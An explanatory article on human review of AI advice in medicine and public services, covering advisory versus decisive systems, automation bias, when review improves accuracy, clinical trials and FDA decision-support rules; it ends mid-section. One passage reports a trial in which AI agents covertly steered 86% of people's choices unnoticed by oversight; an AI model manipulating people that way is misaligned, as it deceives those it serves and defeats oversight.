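# Human Review of AI Advice: Systems That Recommend and Systems That Decide

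## What it means for an AI system to advise rather than decide

In human review of AI advice, a computer system recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. Doctors, loan officers, judges, recruiters and benefits staff work with such systems. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from the rules for medical devices, and EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. How these laws apply depends largely on whether the person actually makes the decision.

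After a radiologist reads a patient's annual mammogram and writes a report, software analyzes the patient's medical record, including the report but not the images. It uses an algorithm that its developers trained on 100,000 earlier cases from ten clinical sites. The software then lists follow-up options, which might include an extra ultrasound, a biopsy or an earlier date for the next mammogram. The clinician reads the list and can order one of the options, something else or nothing, and no follow-up happens without the clinician's order.

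The example comes from *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, explains which medical software it oversees. In the FDA's version, the clinician has enough time and training to assess the studies behind the list, but cannot tell which entries in the record the software used or which of them led it to list a given option. The developers also don't explain how the 100,000 cases divide among the ten sites, or how they vary in breast density and ethnicity, so the clinician cannot judge whether the results carry over to this patient. The clinician is free to reject the list but has almost no basis for doing so. These gaps in information are enough for the FDA to regulate the product as a device.

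### From information to automatic action

An advisory system is an AI system whose output is a recommendation that a person is supposed to accept, change or reject before anything happens. A decisive system is one whose output takes effect without a person's case-by-case judgment, whatever its label says. The reviewer is the person who receives the recommendation and has the authority to depart from it. Software can take several forms between plain information and fully automatic action, and the mammogram case could have gone any of these ways:

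| Form of output | After the mammogram | If the clinician does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The relevant entries in the record appear next to the screening guideline | No order goes out |
| Ranked options | Ultrasound first, biopsy second, early repeat mammogram third | No order goes out |
| A single recommendation | "Consider an ultrasound" | No order goes out |
| A default that stands unless stopped | An ultrasound goes into the diary for Friday, with a cancel button | The ultrasound takes place |
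| Automatic action | The software books the ultrasound and the clinician finds out later | The ultrasound takes place |

In each successive row of the table, the software takes over a little more of the clinician's work, but the last column changes only once. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that this change differs in kind from the gradations around it. They criticize an influential scale of automation levels, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, on which it is just one more increment. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Baum and Laux call the approval requirement a gate, because the process cannot continue without a human act, and the veto window a switch, because the human can redirect a process that would otherwise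 run to the end by itself. The test is whether an order would still go out if the person were absent.

Medical billing draws much the same line, though under confusing names. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains CPT, the catalogue of procedure codes that US physicians use for billing. Its *CPT Appendix S* sorts what it calls autonomous software into three levels. At Level I, the software recommends, and a physician must use judgment to implement or reject the recommendation. At Level II, the software must leave a reasonable opportunity to stop an impending action, for instance by sending an alert. At Level III, in an earlier wording from the AMA, the software starts treatment or other management, and it is up to the physician to contest it. A product can therefore be "autonomous" in the AMA's terms and still be advisory, since at Level I nothing happens until a physician acts.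 According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the AMA has since revised the taxonomy, partly because physicians wanted clearer guidance on when they must interpret an output and when it can stand alone.

One product can advise on some decisions and make others itself. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency before anyone could object. Mammogram software could likewise leave biopsy decisions to the clinician but send reminder letters on its own. It therefore makes more sense to classify each decision than the whole product.

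Baum and Laux acknowledge a limit to the test of imagining the person away. When a clinician clicks "approve" on every list without reading it, the software still can't proceed without the click. But the click adds no judgment, and without a person's judgment the system is decisive rather than advisory.

### Formal authority and actual influence

Before AI made this problem common, the economists Aghion and Tirole had distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A minister who signs whatever the department drafts has formal authority but little real authority. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies this distinction to workplaces that use AI.

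Real authority can shift to advisory software in ordinary ways. Suppose the software's list of options after a mammogram puts an ultrasound first and omits a referral for genetic testing because it missed an old note about the patient's mother. The clinician can easily reject the ultrasound, but noticing the missing referral is much harder because it means going back through the record, which is the work the hospital bought the software to save. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes the general point that whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives appear can shape a decision without having any right to approve it. Tony Bader, a technology executive, sees the same effect in business when a recruiter works from a shortlist or a credit officer from a risk score. He writes in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that a "final signature tells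 us who was accountable" but leaves open who shaped the decision. His article is an opinion piece and does not measure the effect.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports a trial in which 86% of people's choices matched the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. How much of that was due to the agent's influence depends on how often people would have picked the same option unprompted. People still made the final choices, so an observer who checked only who made them would have noticed nothing odd.

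Evidence from the field is harder to interpret. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using HART, a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending but left the decision about custody or rehabilitation to officers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, treats this as a classic case of deference in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), because officers frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The officers may have been deferring, but they would also have agreed with the tool frequently if it was usually correct and they were checking it carefully. The EDPS makes a stronger conceptual point, that a process becomes in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. It concludes that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the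 organisation should presume automation and supervise the system as if it ran alone.

Advice has to change some minds to be useful, so influence by itself is not a fault. Baum and Laux ask whether the reviewer could in principle form the same judgment without the software, and this seems to be what matters. A clinician who can open the radiologist's report and the patient's history has an independent basis for judgment, while a surgeon who sees a tumour's boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay has little. They also describe a less clear case, an intensive-care clinician whose whole sense of which patients are in danger has formed around a warning system's predictions. Even when this clinician overrules the system, their judgment still partly comes from it.

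### What a reviewer needs in order to check advice

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what reviewers need: adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. Any one of these can fail even when the others seem fine.

- Information about the basis of the advice, meaning the inputs, sources, reasoning and test evidence on which it rests. In the FDA's mammogram example the clinician cannot tell which parts of the record the software used.
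- Competence to judge that basis. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence, according to the EDPS.
- Time. Social media companies' subcontractors have moderators assess flagged posts, some of them violent, within seconds.
- Authority to depart from the advice. In Poland, some job-centre managers forbade their advisers to override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories of support.

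A surplus of one of these conditions does little to make up for a lack of another. A reviewer with thirty seconds cannot use a long validation report, and a specialist with a free afternoon cannot check a score if the vendor hides its inputs. Workplaces also tend to lack several of these conditions at once. The Polish advisers had the formal right to override the algorithm, but they were under pressure from managers and had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so.

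Authority is probably the easiest of the four to fake, because it is granted on paper. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use the term "pseudo-options" for powers that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work, or an office that ignores the reviewer's objections by default. Fear of blame can also weaken authority, in a less visible way. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, observes that when responsibility for a decision falls on the algorithm, departing from it looks risky to the person. A clinician can blame the software after following a bad list, but has nobody else to blame after overruling a good one.

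Sterz and colleagues would add to the four conditions that the reviewer has to want to reduce the risk. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had declared and sent out debt notices where the two disagreed. By the EDPS's account, staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the system, but management set volume targets, and many employees passed the notices along without proper review. Such targets also reduce the time for review, which is one of the four conditions, but even a reviewer with plenty of time will find few errors without a reason to look for them. The four conditions therefore look necessary but not quite sufficient.

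### Relying on advice too much or too little

A reviewer who has all of this must still tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, underreliance is rejecting a right one, and appropriate reliance is accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. Automation bias is the human tendency to over-rely on a suggestion because an automated system made it, whereas overreliance is an outcome. The FDA divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because nothing prompted them to.

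| | Reviewer accepts the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance: the patient needs the ultrasound on the list and the clinician does not order it |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance. Automation bias can produce it by commission (the clinician orders a needless biopsy because it is on the list) or by omission (the clinician orders no ultrasound because the list lacks one) | Appropriate reliance |

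The error of omission does not quite fit the table, because there is no recommendation to accept. An omission from the list can be read as advice that nothing more is necessary. Rejecting wrong advice is also not enough, since the clinician may replace it with a different wrong order.

The FDA believes automation bias gets worse under time pressure, and an experiment with AI-assisted mammogram reading showed that it affects experienced radiologists as well as new ones. Barot describes the opposite tendency in forecasting experiments, where people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes turned to human forecasts instead, even when the human forecasts had up to twice the error rate.

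Neither tendency is the same as trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses "trust" to mean a person's attitude to a system and "reliance" to mean what the person does with its advice. A clinician may distrust the software and follow its advice anyway because the waiting room is full.

They also point to a limit of the table, which doesn't show how a clinician reached a decision. A clinician who had settled on an ultrasound before opening the list, and then finds one on it, is counted under "appropriate reliance" without having relied on the list. A clinician who accepts every list is also counted there whenever the software is right. If the software gives the right advice for 95 patients in 100, a clinician who approves everything will get 95 orders right, quite possibly more than without the software, but will catch none of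 the five errors.

A person decided all hundred orders in the thin sense that none would have gone out without the clinician's approval. In the sense that would matter to the five patients with the wrong advice, a person decided only if the clinician had a real chance of noticing the error and ordering something else.

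## Choosing whether the system advises, decides or shares the work

A reviewer can improve a system's decisions by rejecting wrong advice, but can also make them worse by rejecting right advice. The net effect depends on how accurate the system is and how often the reviewer rejects its right and wrong recommendations. An organisation can work this out with a short calculation, and should do so before assuming that adding a reviewer makes the process safer.

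### When review makes decisions more accurate

The software's accuracy, *a*, is the share of its recommendations that are right. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer replaces with the right answer. The wrongful override rate, *w*, is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer replaces with a wrong answer.

After review, the right decisions include the right recommendations that the reviewer left alone, which make up a(1 − w) of all cases. They also include the wrong recommendations that the reviewer repaired, which make up (1 − a)c. So:

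accuracy after review = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

Without review, accuracy would simply be a. Review therefore helps only if (1 − a)c, the repaired cases, exceeds aw, the spoiled ones.

Suppose a hospital's software is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly overrides 5% of its right answers. In 1,000 cases, the software makes 100 errors, and the reviewer fixes 40 of them. The reviewer also changes 45 of the 900 right answers to wrong ones. The hospital ends up with 105 errors instead of 100, and it has also paid for 1,000 reviews.

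| Software's accuracy (a) | Correction rate (c) | Wrongful override rate (w) | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 5% | 89.5% |
| 90% | 40% | 2% | 92.2% |
| 98% | 40% | 2% | 96.8% |
| 98% | 40% | 0.5% | 98.3% |

The condition is equivalent to c/w > a/(1 − a). With software that is 90% accurate, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong recommendation as to spoil a right one. At 98% accuracy, the reviewer has to be more than 49 times as likely. A reviewer who corrects 40% of errors must therefore override less than about 4.4% of right recommendations in the first case, and less than about 0.8% in the second.

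A reviewer who improves the results of one version of the software can therefore worsen those of the next, better version without reviewing any differently. In practice, c and w will probably change too. The errors that remain in better software may be harder to spot, which lowers c, while growing trust in the software may lower both rates. So an organisation has to measure both rates again for each version, using the methods for testing the review.

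### When some errors cost more than others

So far every error has counted the same. Let L be the average harm from the software errors that the reviewer fixes, K the average harm from a wrongful override, and R the cost of each review in time and delay. Review is then worthwhile if:

(1 − a)cL − awK > R

Weighing errors by the harm they cause can change whether review is worthwhile. Suppose software renews prescriptions with 98% accuracy, and a physician corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly overrides 2% of its right answers. In 1,000 renewals, the physician fixes eight errors and introduces about 20. But if the software's errors are dangerous drug interactions, a wrongful override only means an extra visit, and an interaction is ten times as bad as an extra visit, then the physician prevents harm equivalent to 80 extra visits and causes about 20. The review is then worthwhile even though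 it lowers accuracy, provided it costs less than the net harm it prevents.

A reviewer can also do more harm than good despite fixing more errors than they introduce. In the second row of the table, the reviewer fixes 40 errors per 1,000 cases and wrongly overrides the software in 18. If the software picks out emergency patients who need urgent treatment, a wrongful override could send a very sick person home. If each wrongful override is three times as harmful as an error the reviewer fixes, the 18 overrides do more harm than the 40 fixes prevent.

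L covers only the errors that the reviewer fixes. A pharmacist who catches every misplaced decimal point but misses rare drug interactions may have a high correction rate and still prevent little harm if another check would have caught the decimal points.

### How well people and AI do together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments comparing people, AI and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used AI that predates today's language models. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the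 systems, a person made the final decision with the AI's input, so the results apply fairly directly to advisory systems.

The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI at the task, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance relative to the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

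In one of their examples, the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they changed more of its answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. When identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. By the formula above, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on the bird task, because those errors made up 27% of cases and human review raised accuracy by 17 points.

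In a randomized trial with physicians, the AI alone scored much higher than physicians who had access to it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, then a leading language model, alongside their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without GPT-4, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

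The trial doesn't quite show that the physicians made GPT-4's answers worse. They could consult the chatbot as they liked, while the researchers gave the model working alone a carefully developed prompt. A physician who asked a vague question may never have seen the answer behind the model's 92% score, so we can't calculate a correction rate or a wrongful override rate from the scores. Clinicians had also already selected and summarized the facts of each case, which is a large part of a physician's work. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis without physicians. In a companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided what to do for patients, and those with GPT-4 did score higher than those without it.

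A later trial suggests that how the work was organized explains part of the gap. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of cases and scoring with 70 clinicians. The researchers customized GPT-4 to analyze the case itself, compare its analysis with the clinician's, and criticize both. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, against 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who used it. Clinicians therefore came much closer to the AI's level than in the earlier trial, with essentially the same model, but there was still no sign that they improved on its performance.

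These written cases leave out the patient, so trials in working clinics deserve more weight. Penda Health, a network of Kenyan clinics, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes during a visit and flag possible mistakes. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

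Researchers then ran a randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, with 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and used a version of the tool built on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The medical news site ReachMD reports that clinicians with the tool made better decisions and kept better records. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. At those rates, each group would have had only about a hundred failures, probably too few to detect a modest benefit or harm.

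The broadest recent evidence is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update of the 2024 analysis that used AI agents for most of the searching and data extraction. It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this is a correlation across quite different experiments. The authors checked only about 30 papers at each step of the automated work.

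Stronger models have since widened the lead of AI working alone on written cases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors cite this test in a *JAMA* essay and predict that physicians who correct AI will soon be more likely to worsen its care than to improve it. Two of the co-authors have a financial stake in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs the health AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

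The break-even condition supports part of their argument, because a higher *a* means the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change wrongly. But the o3 test compared the model with unaided physicians and measured neither *c* nor *w*. The essay also concedes that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that better scores on steps such as diagnosis need not mean better care. He cites the Kenyan trial, where decisions improved but the main patient outcome did not. His objection applies equally to trials that favour physicians working with AI, since most of them measure performance on the same steps.

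### Other ways to divide the work

Reviewing advice on every case is only one arrangement, and often a poor use of the reviewer's time.

| Arrangement | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on every case | Recommends an action | Decides each case |
| Second reader | Reaches its own answer separately | Reaches an answer too; a person settles disagreements |
| Sorting by risk | Scores each case to set how much human attention it gets | Spends more time on the risky cases |
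| Checking a human decision | Comments on a decision that a person has drafted | Decides first, then revises if the comment is convincing |
| Automatic action with sampled review | Acts | Checks some of the actions afterwards |

Sorting cases helps because the software is more accurate on some than on others. Suppose that it can mark 100 of 1,000 cases as doubtful, and that it is right on 70% of those and 99% of the rest, or 96.1% overall. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the software's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers will lower accuracy to 92.9% by reviewing every case. If the same reviewer looks only at the doubtful cases, accuracy rises to 97.0%, with a tenth of the work. However, nobody looks at the nine errors among the other 900 cases, so the benefit depends on how well the software can identify doubtful cases.

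#### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists.

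The AI arrangement found 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for ordinary double reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and which come to light before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This is 12% lower, but the statistical uncertainty runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the result shows that the AI arrangement was not much worse on this measure, but not whether it was better.

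The interim results also showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). That means about 112 readings for every 100 women instead of 200.

The software decided how many radiologists would read each examination, but it only advised them on whether the woman had cancer. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial does not show how the software would perform alone. It also does not separate the effect of sorting the examinations from the effect of marking the images, so a clinic that bought only one of these functions could not count on the same results.

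#### AI as second reader or checker

A second reader is more valuable the more its mistakes differ from the first reader's. If a radiologist and a program each miss 20% of cancers, and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of cancers will be missed by both. If they tend to miss cancers in the same images, the figure could be close to 20%. Two readers also raise more false alarms than one, so someone has to settle their disagreements.

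Giving the software the person's answer first can also make its analysis less independent. Everett and colleagues re-examined 58 of their cases. The AI's analysis contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when the clinician went first and the AI received those diagnoses. A hospital that wants an independent second reading should therefore withhold the clinician's diagnoses from the software until it has finished its own analysis.

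When an AI checks a human draft, the clinician decides first, and the AI's comments may then improve that decision. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement at two Nigerian clinics, where health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after reading the AI's feedback. AI Consult in Kenya works similarly. According to epocrates, a clinical reference service, its green, yellow and red alerts were ones that clinicians were free to ignore.

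The break-even condition still applies, with the clinician's accuracy in place of the software's. A clinician who is right 75% of the time benefits if the comments are more than three times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to change a right one to wrong, a much lower threshold than 49. Among the clinicians who went first in the trial by Everett and colleagues, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis. Meeting the condition shows that the clinician does better with the tool than without it, but the software alone might do better still.

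#### Review that loosens in stages in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews the issued prescriptions daily. In the third, a physician checks a sample once a week. The same product therefore advises for the first 100 patients and decides from then on.

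The stakes are low because the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients put on their skin, and it does not handle severe acne. A wrong cream may irritate someone's skin, but the patient can stop using it, so a review the next day can still help. It would help much less with a drug that causes harm with the first dose.

The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, but this does not show how many of the recommendations were correct. Clinicians could have accepted some that were wrong, and those they rejected could have been right or wrong.

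A hundred patients is also a small number for detecting rare harm. If the AI made a serious error for one patient in 500, there would be an 82% chance of no such error in the first 100 patients, and a 37% chance of none even in 500. A first stage without serious errors can rule out frequent ones, but provides little evidence about rare ones.

Utah had already met opposition to this kind of design. In an earlier pilot, an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. In the first stage, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the physician reviews them soon after they go out, and in the third, checks only a random sample. The law firm Dinsmore's note *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts the first stage at 250 renewals for each class of drug and the final sample at about 10%.

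In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused, and the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) gives as the reason that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. This was true, but the board was worried about renewals without clinical oversight, which could not happen in the first stage. The state's better answer was that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before each new stage. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that under staged designs of this kind, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

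### Reasons other than accuracy for keeping a person

A hospital or a public agency may want a person to decide even if the software would make fewer mistakes. The usual reasons are responsibility, the ability to contest a decision, and values.

The argument from responsibility is that someone should have to answer for a decision that changes another person's life. A physician who signs a prescription can explain it and can lose a licence over it. Critics can reply that it makes little sense to blame a reviewer who has thirty seconds per case, and that the law can hold the company directly responsible. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability in its terms of service for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, so an injured patient can pursue the company whether or not a physician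 looked at the prescription. This deals with compensation fairly well, but the patient still has nobody who weighed the case and can explain the choice.

Contestability means that people affected by a decision can have it reconsidered by someone with the power to change it. That person need not review every case in advance. In the Doctronic pilot, patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician's review at any point. However, people have to suspect an error before they can use this right. A patient will know at once if the AI refuses a renewal, but may not notice if it renews a drug that no longer suits them. Appeals are therefore a better remedy for wrongful refusals than for wrongful approvals.

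Values matter because some decisions have no single right answer, and then *a* has no clear meaning. A frail patient may have to choose between a treatment that offers more time and one that offers more comfort. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities* (2026) compares the values behind the decisions of physicians and 12 language models on 50 clinical cases, each with two possible choices. If a physician and a model disagree on such a case, neither has necessarily made a mistake. This is a good reason for a person to decide, but that person should arguably be the patient, since a physician's priorities may differ from the patient's as much as the model's do.

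John Whyte, chief executive of the AMA, answered the *JAMA* essay by arguing that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. That seems right, but it is a better argument for having physicians talk to and examine patients than for having them approve each software output.

These reasons can justify review that lowers accuracy, but the lost accuracy still matters. In the third row of the earlier table, adding a reviewer raises errors from 20 to about 32 per 1,000 cases. An organisation that keeps the reviewer for the sake of responsibility accepts about 12 extra errors per 1,000 cases, and the people affected should be able to find that out.

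### Which arrangement suits which work

Having the system advise on every case works well when the reviewer is at least as good as the software or has information the software lacks, perhaps because the patient is in the room. It also suits decisions that are hard to reverse, provided there are few enough for the reviewer to study each one. A clinician whose review improves treatment plans may still do harm when reviewing routine renewals.

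If people already do the work well and mostly need help catching lapses, it is probably safer to have AI check their decisions. They still use their judgment, and the checks add little burden when alerts are rare and usually right. A separate second reading makes sense when missing something is far worse than a false alarm and the two readers tend to make different mistakes.

Sorting by risk needs a large volume of mostly easy cases, as in breast screening, and good evidence that the cases marked low-risk really are. That evidence should come from the population the software will serve, because a score that works in Sweden may fail among women of different ages or with denser breasts.

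Automatic action with sampled review is best where the software clearly outperforms the available reviewers, chooses among only a few actions, and makes errors that are quickly noticed and easy to undo. It is a poor safeguard against rare disasters. If one prescription renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, 5,000 renewals would include about five dangerous ones, and a random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time. For a drug with that risk, a physician should approve each renewal before the patient takes the drug, unless tests show that physicians' own mistakes cause more harm than their reviews prevent.

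## When US medical rules treat software as support for a clinician

In US medicine, the kind of advice that software gives also helps determine whether the FDA regulates it. Software that helps to diagnose, treat or prevent disease normally counts as a medical device, and its maker may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016, removed five kinds of software from the definition of a device by adding section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Four cover hospital administration, healthy living, patient records, and the storage and display of data. The fifth, in section 520(o)(1)(E), is clinical decision support, which gives information or recommendations for preventing, diagnosing or treating a patient's condition.

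Clinical decision support escapes regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. The software does not take in or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from sensors and similar equipment.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives the professional recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
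4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on them.

A maker applies the criteria to each function of a product separately. If a program lists treatment options and also measures tumours on scans, the list may be exempt from regulation, but the measuring function is still regulated. Software that meets all four criteria is still a device if it belongs in the highest-risk class of devices, if blood banks use it in preparing blood for transfusion, or if the government formally finds it reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

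The FDA has issued guidance on how it interprets the statute's criteria, but the guidance is not binding, so a maker can satisfy the statute in some other way. Excluded software needs no application to the agency, so the maker is usually the first to judge whether its product qualifies for the exclusion.

### What data the software can use

The first criterion is about the form of the data. The FDA counts X-rays, CT scans, ultrasound and pathology slides as medical images, along with ordinary photographs that software analyzes for a medical purpose. A signal is the raw response of a laboratory instrument or of a sensor that measures the body. A pattern is a series of repeated measurements, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG) trace, or a genetic sequence.

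Software counts as support for a clinician if it reads laboratory glucose results and a prediabetes diagnosis in the patient's record, then lists next steps such as more frequent visits or a referral. It doesn't count if it analyzes readings from a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes to catch low blood sugar, because those readings form a pattern.

The line is less clear for measurements that fall between these two cases. The FDA treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern, even if the software takes them from the patient's record. But software can interpret a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry results and suggest intravenous fluids without failing this criterion. It can also use the average daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease. The FDA acknowledges that single and continuous measurements lie on a continuum, and it gives examples rather than a cut-off.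 The maker of a program that reads blood pressure three times a day would have to argue from the nearest example.

The second criterion concerns what the data mean and how well established they are. Medical information includes what clinicians might discuss with each other or with a patient, such as symptoms, test results and discharge summaries. It also includes reliable general sources such as clinical guidelines, peer-reviewed studies and approved drug labels. A radiologist's written report therefore counts as medical information, but the image it describes does not.

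Software that matches a patient's high blood pressure to current treatment guidelines meets the criteria. A program fails if it proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings but draws on information that nobody can trace to accepted sources. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), attributes this failure to the second criterion alone. In most of the agency's other examples, software that fails the second criterion also fails the first because it works from an image or a signal.

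### Recommendations and directives

The third criterion depends partly on who receives the advice. The FDA defines a health care professional as anyone whom a state or similar body licenses, registers or certifies to provide health care, including nurses, pharmacists, dentists and social workers as well as physicians. A program that calculates insulin doses for patients fails the criterion and remains a device, as does other software that advises patients or their caregivers.

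The FDA reads the criterion to cover software that informs or influences a professional's decision, but not software that replaces or directs the professional's judgment. A list of options meets the criterion, even if it is ranked, but a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" does not.

A program that warns a clinician prescribing digoxin, a heart drug, that the patient's potassium is low meets the criteria. Another program estimates from symptoms and a blood test whether digoxin has poisoned a patient, and indicates an antidote for patients at high risk. It fails the third criterion because it gives a specific diagnosis or treatment, and the fourth because the decision is urgent.

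Neither program treats patients by itself, so both are advisory. The FDA regulates some advisory systems as devices but not others, so a product can be a regulated device without deciding anything. Buyers should not assume that a regulated device acts alone, or that clinicians actually check software that is excluded from regulation as a device.

#### When there is only one suitable option

The rule against specific outputs creates a problem when a patient has only one good option. A program that showed only that option would fail, but it might pass if it added a few poor alternatives. Since January 2026, the FDA has applied enforcement discretion to software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for this software, even though they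 legally apply.

The FDA pairs each example of this policy with similar software that it would still regulate:

| Covered by enforcement discretion | Still regulated |
|---|---|
| Predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event within the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
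| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one course of care | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements |

The examples seem broader than the rule. Several antibiotics may suit the same infection, and a risk estimate is not a treatment option. The closest thing to a standard is in an example about diagnosis, which lets software name a single condition if the alternatives are "highly improbable". A program that recommends one treatment and omits other reasonable ones would probably not qualify, but clinicians will often disagree about whether a second option is reasonable.

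### What independent review requires

To meet the fourth criterion, the professional has to be able to make the decision on their own judgment. The FDA recommends four kinds of disclosure:

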